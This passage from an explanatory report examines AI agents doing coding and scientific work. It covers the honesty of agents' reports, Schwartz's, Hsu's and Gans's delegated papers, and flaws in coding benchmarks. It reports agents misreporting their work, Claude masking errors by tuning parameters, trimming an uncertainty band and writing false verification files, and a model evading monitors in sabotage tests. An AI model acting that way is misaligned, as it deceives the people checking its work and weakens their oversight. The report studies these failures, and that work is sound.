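These findings are already somewhat dated. Yang and colleagues drew their reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. The version that Tang and colleagues used covers January to April 2026, and about 95 percent of its responses with a recorded model came from Claude models. Reports from later models seem to be more honest. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 found a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The 37 percent figure may therefore be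 too high for the best models of late 2026.

Progress has been uneven, however. Anthropic found its later model Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Pressure from users can have a similar effect. *Low-Cost Assays* also tested what agents do when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In all six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 and two other set-ups never did this.

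### Polish without care

Reviewers have long used appearance to decide where to spend their time. A software project with a long history of small changes, clear documentation and thorough tests had probably taken someone weeks, and that person had probably noticed the worst problems along the way. In research, reviewers read a well-organised paper with careful figures the same way. These signs were useful because careless people seldom went to so much trouble.

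Willison says that he can use an agent to create a repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful introduction and comprehensive tests in half an hour. It looks identical to a project that someone has worked on with great care, and it might even be as good, but he can't tell by looking, even when the project is his own. He now cares more about whether somebody has used the software every day for two weeks than about how the repository looks.

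Tests and documentation are still useful, because a test can catch a bug whoever wrote it. But readers can no longer use them to judge the person behind them. Feng and Liu list "polished mediocrity" among the likely harms of vibe research. Redwood Research goes further and suggests that AI systems are getting better at making their work *seem* good faster than they are getting better at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. This is an impression from using the models, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if training rewards work that looks right to the grader.

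The team in the earlier example produces 50 items a week, five of them defective, and has time to review ten. If reviewers pick the ten at random, they will see one defective item on average and catch it 70 percent of the time, so 4.3 defects escape, as before. If careless work looks careless, and the ten most suspicious items include half of the defective ones, reviewers catch 1.75 defects and 3.25 escape. If every item looks equally tidy, reviewers lose that signal and are back to picking at random, with 4.3 defects escaping.

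### Watching something that is usually right

People tend to watch a machine less closely after it has been right many times, which is called automation complacency. Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem decades before language models. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseer's abilities decline. Lee and See, whose work Feng and Liu draw on, argued that people need to match their trust to what a system can do. People who trust it too much accept its errors without question, and those who trust it too little stop using it.

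Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. Someone who reviews ten items a day will see a defective one about once a day if 10 percent of items are defective, but only about once every two working weeks if 1 percent are. At the lower rate, skimming the work will have the same result as reading it carefully on most days. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that his colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. He also said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

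Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose a team reviews all 50 of its weekly items, the defect rate p is 10 percent, and reviewers catch a share c of 70 percent, so 1.5 defects escape. A better model halves p to 5 percent, but the reviewers relax and catch only 30 percent of defects, so 1.75 escape. The team's records would look like great progress, because reviewers would be finding 0.75 defects a week instead of 3.5. These numbers are also invented, but real teams face the same difficulty, because a fall in the number of defects caught can mean either better work or worse checking.

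Carefully reading a model's output may not be worth the time when errors are rare and easy to fix, as with Willison's database lookups. Gui's results suggest that harder jobs still need careful reading, because models that worked honestly on easy problems often looked for shortcuts on difficult ones.

Mosier and colleagues found in experiments published in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to simply accept the machine's answer. Those experiments long predate coding agents, and someone with 50 pull requests to approve may feel accountable but still lack the time to read them.

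### When better models are enough

Better models could solve much of this problem. They make fewer mistakes, which lowers p, and they can review work as well as produce it. A model is fast enough to read every item, so r can return to 1, and a good one might catch more mistakes than a tired person would.

There is evidence for both kinds of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Flags for misbehaviour are not a count of bugs, but if a new model similarly halved p, E in the original example would fall from 4.3 to 2.15, still more than three times the level before delegation.

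Better review can catch more unfaithful claims in agents' reports. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for such claims, it caught 60 percent of them. They then built a checker called FaithDetector around the same model, using the kinds of misreporting they had identified to guide it through each claim and the matching records. FaithDetector caught 87 percent, and about 9 percent of its alarms were false, down from 21 percent.

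The table applies those catch rates to the team with 50 items a week and p at 10 percent. Finding a false claim in a report differs from finding a defect in code, so the last two rows are only illustrations.

| Who reviews the work | Share reviewed (r) | Catch rate (c) | Escaped defects a week (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who have time for 10 items | 0.2 | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| People, if they had time for all 50 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
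| A model, given a simple request | 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| A model, guided through each claim | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The guided reviewer almost restores the original 0.6, even though the agents that write the code are no better. More generally, E stays level only if p × (1 − r × c) falls as fast as n rises. If output grows fivefold, that product has to fall to a fifth of its old value. A team that produces more each time its models improve may never see E fall.

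Because checkers share blind spots, E cannot fall below n × p × s, however many of them read every item. With 50 items and p at 10 percent, the team can bring E back to 0.6 only if s is below 12 percent. If s is 5 percent, three checkers who each miss a fifth of the other errors would reduce E to about 0.3, well below the target. But if output then rose to 250 items at the same p and s, at least 1.25 defects would escape each week, and only a lower p or a different kind of check could reduce that number.

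Improvements in p can also come with losses elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that more accurate models make more similar errors. If so, s may rise as p falls. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors in tests that told it to carry out sabotage. A new release may therefore misbehave less often overall, while the misbehavior that remains is harder to detect.

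Evidence from real projects doesn't yet settle how much AI reviewers help. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects, up to February 2026. In projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually or rapidly, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents reached a decision faster for the amount of code than reviews by people alone. But most combinations of people and AI also showed more warning signs of poor review.

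Both results have limitations. Zhong and colleagues divided review time by the size of the change, and agents tended to review larger changes, which makes their reviews look quicker. The warning signs describe the review process and do not count defects. One sign appears whenever the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, so an AI reviewer that runs on every change always triggers it. The study therefore cannot show whether AI reviewers caught more or fewer defects than people did.

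## What happened when scientists delegated whole papers?

The fullest account of a scientist delegating a whole paper to a language model is *Vibe Physics*, an essay by Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist whose model faked a plot. In the essay, which Anthropic published in March 2026, Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory using only text prompts. He found a long series of errors in the drafts but is proud of the final paper. The physicist Stephen Hsu and the economist Joshua Gans tried something similar with worse results, although both are experienced researchers and had models check one another's work.

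### A problem he could have solved himself

Schwartz first gave all the leading models a one-paragraph prompt asking for the finished paper, and they "all failed pitifully". He then decided to coach Claude as he would a second-year graduate student. He chose the kind of project he gives such students, one with an established method and a clear end point. He was confident he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

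The calculation concerns what happens when an electron collides with its antiparticle, the positron, and a spray of other particles flies out. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. They work out what share of the momentum flows along each of three perpendicular directions, call the shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and compute:

C = 3 × (λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

If everything flies out along a single line, one share is 1, the others are 0, and C is 0. If the spray is equally strong in all directions, each share is one third and C is 1. Three particles always fly out in a plane, so one of their shares is 0. Their C is highest when they have equal energies and are 120 degrees apart. The other two shares are then one half each, and C is 3 × ½ × ½ = ¾. A value above ¾ requires at least four particles.

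The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict how often each value of C occurs, but nobody can solve it exactly, so physicists use a series of approximations. The simplest allows only three particles and predicts a sudden drop to zero at ¾. The next allows a fourth particle and includes a term proportional to the square of the logarithm of C − ¾, which grows without limit as C approaches ¾ from above. Real collisions show neither the sudden drop nor the unlimited growth. Physicists correct the prediction by resummation, which means finding the pattern that such terms follow in every later approximation and adding them all up at once.

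Resummation depends on a factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into simpler parts. This one has a part for the initial high-energy process, one for each of the three jets of particles, and one for the low-energy particles radiated between them. Schwartz and two colleagues had already worked out such formulas for two related measures of shape. Schwartz (2026) notes in the resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, that data are fairly sparse near this point, so the interest is more in the theory than in better measurements.

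Schwartz could send text prompts to Claude Code and paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, but he could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each propose a plan, then had the models merge the plans into one with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote the results of each task to a separate file and consulted those files later, which worked better than one long conversation. The project filled the last two weeks of December 2025. It took more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and over 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine.

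### The errors and what caught them

In the first stage, Claude completed seven of the 14 tasks and reported that it was ready for the next stage, but Schwartz noticed that the other seven were missing. In the second stage, Claude crashed partway through a task and lost its record of the conversation, so he restarted it and asked for one task at a time, with a summary for him to read before it continued.

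After three days Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. By 22 December the paper looked professional, with plausible equations and plots that matched expectations. "Then, I actually read it," Schwartz writes. He told Claude to compare the draft with its files one by one, and found that some formulas differed from those in Claude's own notes. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude admitted that it had been "masking the problem" by adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch.

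Claude corrected these errors, and after a couple more days its own checks found no others. It also produced an attractive plot with an uncertainty band, which physicists make by varying certain arbitrary choices in the calculation and shading the range of results. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation, but Claude had dropped one because it made the band too wide, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz discovered this himself and concluded that he would have to check every step.

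The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, on which everything else in the paper depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not spot the problem right away. He took hours to confirm it, then told Claude in two sentences that the part describing the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did so successfully. The published version measures only the jets' motion out of the plane of the three main particles, which no earlier formula of this kind had done.

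Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to run. For example, any correct formula of this type must agree with the simpler approximations where they are valid, and must not depend on certain arbitrary choices. Both of these standard checks exposed mistakes. Claude could run one in about five minutes, while Schwartz would expect a student who did not know the check to need two weeks.

Sometimes the check itself was false. When Schwartz asked Claude to show that its formulas reproduced the simpler approximation, Claude repeatedly wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. The draft also contained an unsupported claim that low-energy particles change C in proportion to their energy. When Schwartz made Claude start again from first principles, Claude found that the effect depends on the square of their momentum out of the plane. GPT eventually solved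 the integral needed for that part, although the abstract credits Claude with all the calculations.

Near the end, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in full and asked GPT and Gemini to check them. The models caught errors in each other's work, and agreement among all three was usually a good sign. But Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left a stray logarithm of 4π. The models shared a blind spot of the kind described earlier, and Schwartz caught the error because he knew the procedure.

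### How good was the paper?

Schwartz considers the paper a valuable contribution to quantum field theory, mainly because new factorisation theorems are rare. He also thinks his own expertise was essential, because Claude was "sloppy" and he had to judge whether its work was right. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, and says that Claude sped up his research tenfold. Two weeks is about six to eleven times faster than three to five months, so tenfold is near the top of the range implied by his estimate, which he did not test by timing the work without Claude.

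Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, and the draft of 22 December listed it as one. arXiv, where physicists post their papers, doesn't allow this, on the grounds that a language model cannot take responsibility. He thought that was a good point. He described Claude's work in the acknowledgements and added that he "is fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

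Anthropic had an obvious interest in publishing the essay, which advises students to buy a $20 subscription to a language model. Natelson (2026), a physicist in a different specialty, calls Schwartz "not exactly unbiased" in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*. He accepts that the tools speed up some kinds of work but reports that a colleague found them much less effective on poorly explored problems. He discusses the method and its effect on training students, but not whether the formula is correct. An anonymous reader of his blog asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked.

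Schwartz reports that other physicists are reading and using the paper, and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. That is encouraging, but it doesn't independently verify the calculation. The main evidence that the paper is right is still Schwartz's own checking and the paper's agreement with earlier results and a standard simulation program. His account of the errors is more convincing than his praise of the result, because neither he nor Anthropic had much to gain by exaggerating the errors.

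### A test that measured the wrong thing

Hsu's paper appeared in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu calls it perhaps the first published article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. He had been testing models on a paper he wrote in 2014, which was useful because he knew the subject so well. GPT-5 summarised the 2014 paper perfectly and later in the conversation suggested a new way to approach its topic.

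In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version in which it does. Under relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so a theory's predictions must not depend on how one divides spacetime into successive moments.

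GPT-5 proposed a test based on an equation developed by the physicists Tomonaga and Schwinger. Imagine the present moment as a surface stretching through all of space. Push the surface slightly forward in time at a point x, then at a distant point y, and work out the resulting quantum state. Then do the same in the opposite order. The theory passes if the two results agree, which physicists write as:

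[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here δ/δσ(x) is the effect of the push at x, |Ψ⟩ is the state, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders.

Hsu used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, with one copy of a model proposing each step and others checking it. He believed this arrangement, with a person overseeing it, sharply reduced errors. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he also warned that working with AI was like collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

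Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, soon objected. In the first version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (Oppenheim, 2025), he wrote that he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, but that it was unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had already shown in 1990 that nonlinear quantum mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals. After a closer look, he updated the post on 7 December 2025 with the more serious complaint that GPT-5's test had nothing to do with nonlinearity.

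Oppenheim set out the argument in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a local theory, what happens at a point depends only on conditions at that point. He compared several theories and found that the local ones pass the test and the nonlocal ones fail, whether or not they are linear. Weinberg's nonlinear theory is local, so it passes even though it allows faster-than-light signals.

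The test doesn't detect the problem because it leaves out entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Before anyone measures, Bob's particle is equally likely to be up or down, so its average spin is 0. If Alice measures hers and finds it up, Bob's is certain to be down, and its average becomes −1. Bob cannot detect this change in ordinary quantum mechanics, but in Weinberg's theory the average is part of the rule that governs his particle, so Alice's measurement immediately changes how it behaves.

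Hsu's paper acknowledges that Weinberg's theory passes the test under the usual assumptions. It then argues that nonlinear evolution would undermine one of those assumptions, so the theory fails. Oppenheim calls this step unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, gives a short proof that local nonlinear theories satisfy the condition and concludes that Hsu's central claim is incorrect. Diósi and Oppenheim disagree about whether such theories fit relativity in every sense, but agree that the theories pass this test. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) was treating the argument that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as rebutted.

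Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's post. He pointed to a newer nonlinear theory by Kaplan and Rajendran, which they designed to avoid faster-than-light signals but which fails his test. He suggested this might be because "the new conditions are more powerful than you think". He accepted that the older results might make nonlinear theories very hard to construct, but thought the question still deserved a closer look, since researchers keep proposing such theories. This is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't answer Oppenheim's objection that the test detects nonlocality. The Kaplan and Rajendran theory is nonlocal in Oppenheim's sense, so it would fail on his account too.

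Kajuri, also a physicist, judges the idea more favorably in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He would have been impressed if a graduate student had come up with it, though he notes that Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint. He thinks the test may still help to rule out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's. But he found another gap, which is that GPT-5 had not connected the problem with a result by Torre and Varadarajan. In the late 1990s they had shown that the Tomonaga-Schwinger approach breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest quantum field. Hsu replied that they had found an obstacle to combining many small pushes into a large one, whereas his test concerns the small pushes themselves.

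Even if part of the idea survives, the checks on Hsu's paper failed. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none found the flaw until he pointed them towards it. The journal had accepted the paper after peer review, and Oppenheim himself had missed the flaw at first. He used Claude to polish his rebuttal and to simulate a round of peer review. Three months later, Schwartz's essay gave Hsu's paper as another example of AI in physics without mentioning the objections.

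Hsu, like Schwartz, accepted responsibility in print. He wrote in his acknowledgements that he checked all aspects of the paper and "assumes full responsibility for its content". He also wrote that he used the models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". In a separate account, however, he credited GPT-5 with the main idea and the models with calculations and with generating the finished paper. A reader commenting on Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* noticed the discrepancy. Readers can learn from a statement of responsibility whom to blame for an error, but Hsu's did not prevent one, and a referee could not have learned from his acknowledgements where to look for it.

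### A year of finishing everything

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, delegated many papers instead of one. He had earlier used OpenAI's o1-pro to produce a paper in under an hour, and *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 working through a list of undeveloped ideas as quickly as he could. He skipped the usual discussions with colleagues, released only the papers he was satisfied with, discarded many others, and relied on journals to judge the quality of those he released. He ended the year with many working papers and a few acceptances, none at top journals.

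Gans had expected mathematical mistakes, so he checked the derivations carefully. The errors he missed were about what the mathematics meant. His papers use game theory, in which a result depends on what each player knows and on what counts as a stable outcome, or equilibrium. Some of the equilibria he described were incomplete. He used to keep his models simple and work back and forth between the equations and his intuition, which exposed such gaps. The language models made it easy to produce more general and complicated mathematics, which he could no longer follow intuitively.

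Referees caught these problems, and Gans was able to repair each paper. It was rare for more than one referee to notice a problem, he writes, "but thankfully, there was always one". But Gans could only count the flaws that somebody reported, and if a second referee seldom noticed the same flaw as the first, there may have been others that no referee saw. For example, if each of three referees independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw, two or more will notice it in about 10 percent of flawed papers, only one will notice it in 38 percent, and nobody will in 51 percent.

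Gans also spent days believing he had results he did not have, because the models stated them so confidently. He had different models look for faults in each other's work and used a commercial tool for checking research papers, but these checks only partly solved the problem.

His other problem was that he finished too much. Before AI, he would reach a difficult point in his research and ask whether the idea was worth the effort. With AI, he reached far fewer of these points. He enjoyed solving the reasonably hard problems in his papers about waiting at airports and leaving a theatre, and did not realise how minor the papers were until referees told him. He also made better papers worse by adding long extensions that were easy to write but not worth reading.

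Gans called his attempt to do fast research with little human input a failure, but he plans to keep using AI. He intends to wait at least a month before releasing a paper, present more of his work to colleagues, and stop more often to ask whether a project is worth doing. His evidence is limited to his own recollection of a year with models that are now old. Deciding when to stop would probably still be difficult with better models, and could get harder as finishing a paper takes even less effort.

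### Knowledge, checks and the choice of problem

Schwartz did better than Hsu and Gans partly because he knew much more about what his answer had to look like. The other two also had relevant expertise, since Hsu had published on nonlinear quantum mechanics and Gans was working in his own field. But Schwartz had helped to develop the method, and earlier work by Catani and Webber had established how the troublesome terms should behave. When a formula disagreed with these results, he knew there was an error before he had found it.

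Hsu also had a known answer to compare with. Weinberg's theory allows faster-than-light signals, so a good test for conflicts with relativity should reject it. The theory passed, which was a warning about the test, but the paper instead added an argument for why the theory should fail, and that argument was wrong. Claude had done something similar for Schwartz when it adjusted parameters until the plots agreed. Comparing with a known result is useful only if someone looks for the error when the results don't match.

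The checks also differed in how much they depended on the models' judgement. Schwartz checked results against a simulation program and standard limits, neither of which relied on a model's opinion. He still found serious errors after an early plot showed excellent agreement with the simulation, so he needed several such checks as well as his own reading. Hsu relied more on models criticising each other's reasoning. Schwartz's experience suggests that this is a good way to find slips in algebra, but the errors in Hsu's and Gans's papers were mainly about whether the mathematics answered the question, which even a computer-checked proof would not have settled.

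Schwartz's choice of problem made both kinds of checking easier. He picked a question he already knew was worth answering, with an established method and a clear end point. GPT-5 suggested the approach in Hsu's paper, so Hsu also had to judge whether it addressed the question. Gans had many ideas of his own but too few reasons to drop them. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) later let Claude look for problems that suited it. Claude found links between his calculations and more than a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Many of these links were correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about.

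These three cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The researchers used different models on different problems, and successes are more likely than failures to become widely read essays. Schwartz writes that most of his later attempts at ambitious problems with AI have failed.

The models have also improved a great deal. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. The best models solved about 60 percent of them in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved problems whose answers were not already known. Schwartz's list of errors is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would make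 them.

A result from September 2026 shows how much easier delegation is when the answer is simple to check. Von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, had challenged AI companies to extend a calculation about colliding particles to a new level of precision, and Anthropic did it within about a month. His essay *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) explains that the calculation followed a clear recipe from earlier papers, cost about $1,000 and was particularly easy to verify. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel for the essay, and he had not seen the model's logs, but other scientists could try similar problems with the same publicly available model.

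## Is the code good enough for a professional to accept?

Code that passes its tests can still be too poor to accept, because tests check only what a program does today, while a maintainer has to understand the code, repair it and build on it for years. In a study published in March 2026, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The models studied date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones write better code, but in November 2026 the leading model in Anthropic's comparison still scored just under 50 percent on a stricter benchmark.

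### A change that works and still fails review

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a small task from the C++ project jsonschema. The programmer has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints a message to the program's error output, prefixed with "warning:". The rest of the program should use it for every warning.

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function, LOG_WARNING, for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see no difference. But if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to save warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each long warning, and the rest would still go to the screen. A maintainer can catch this problem by reading the diff, but a test of what the program prints today cannot, because the output is correct.

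Maintainers also object to many faults that tests don't detect, such as edits to unrelated files, code that doesn't follow the project's conventions, or duplicates of existing functions. In a shared project, someone else has to deal with these faults later.

### What four maintainers would have merged

Until early 2026, AI companies mostly measured coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. Its change passes if the tests for that bug, which the model never sees, now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken.

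METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass the benchmark's tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

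Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 percent, which means they accept the model's work half as often as previously merged human work. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automated tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

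The 68 percent is based on only 47 changes, so sampling error alone could plausibly put the true rate anywhere from about 55 to 80 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The main finding would hold even at 55 percent, because the average gap would still be more than 15 points.

Fussiness about style doesn't explain the gap either. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. Even when METR counted every change that was at least 80 percent of the way there, the models' scores were only about half of what the tests suggested. Some of the objections were also serious. Maintainers rejected changes that had passed every test for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the problem at all.

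The mix of reasons for rejection shifted as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't properly fix the bug. Maintainers accepted few additional changes from Claude Opus 4, but many of its failures were now due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

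METR helped the models by removing stray debugging files from their changes and telling the maintainers not to mind if a change came without new tests. But the models also had a more important disadvantage, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human changes had usually been through at least one round of review before they were merged. METR says that it did not find a limit on what the models can do, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. It thinks the gap may help to explain why developers in its separate 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

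The tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so we can't infer how maintainers would receive a large new feature. It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster overall, but the difference was small enough to be chance when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster.

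### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

METR found that the tests passed too much work that should have failed. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it created in 2024 from an older benchmark, for other reasons. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many tests rejected correct work and that the models had been trained on some of the answers.

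OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the problems. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three.

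That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

The other problem was that models had already seen some of the answers. The benchmark's projects are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included an option that the Django web framework introduced in a later version. The hidden tests required that option, but the problem description didn't mention it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some original problems or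 fixes. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix with its exact line numbers.

OpenAI had a commercial interest here, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But it also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

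OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models had gone from passing 23.3 percent of its public tasks to 80.3 percent in eight months. One review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgement, found that 27 percent of the tasks were broken. Human engineers put the figure at 34 percent.

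If 30 percent of tasks are broken and a model passes 80 percent of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes are poor evidence of skill, because some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass, and to pass the others, a model would have had to guess an unstated requirement or already know it.

### Grading the whole change

Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed FrontierCode to answer METR's question without calling in a maintainer every time. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. They also listed what they would require before merging.

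Some of these criteria are blockers, such as fixing the bug or leaving unrelated files alone. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise it earns marks for each criterion it meets, including minor ones such as readability. Hidden tests check behaviour, and a language model judges style against the maintainer's written instructions. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. Before a task was used, its writer checked whether a deliberately lazy solution could pass and whether a good but unusual one could fail.

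When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released a day later, scored 29.3 percent on the hardest 50 and cleared every blocker in 30.2 percent of attempts, according to Digital Applied. A blocker is a failure that a maintainer had called grounds for refusal. The two figures are close because nearly all the failures were blockers, and changes that cleared them lost few further marks.

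Cognition replaced these tasks in October. According to its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new ones come from 55 percent more projects and include 43 percent more blockers. Their model solutions change 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1, an interim revision. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 49.1 percent in Anthropic's own comparison.

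| Model | Version 1.0, Main (June 2026) | Version 1.1, Main (autumn 2026) | Version 2.0 (October and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2 | – | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 49.1% |

Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. June's 13.4 percent comes from the hardest third of an easier benchmark, so the rise to November's 49.1 percent doesn't mean that quality almost quadrupled. The same Claude Opus 5.5 model scored nine points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. Comparisons within a column are safer and still show a good deal of progress, but the models ran in different agent programs and at different settings. For example, Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high setting for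 reasoning effort, while its comparison used a medium setting for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1 percent. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum setting and scored lower than at the setting below.

Cognition also trains coding models, and it used this benchmark to advertise one of them. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that the model came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 and cost much less. Six weeks later, Cognition's new version of the benchmark put SWE-2 almost 19 points behind GPT-6 Astra, up from three. Cognition would probably not have published that result if it had wanted only to promote its own model. For buyers, the result also shows that two models with similar scores on one set of tasks may be far apart on harder ones.

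Outsiders cannot inspect most of FrontierCode because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't learn the answers. That is sensible after what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

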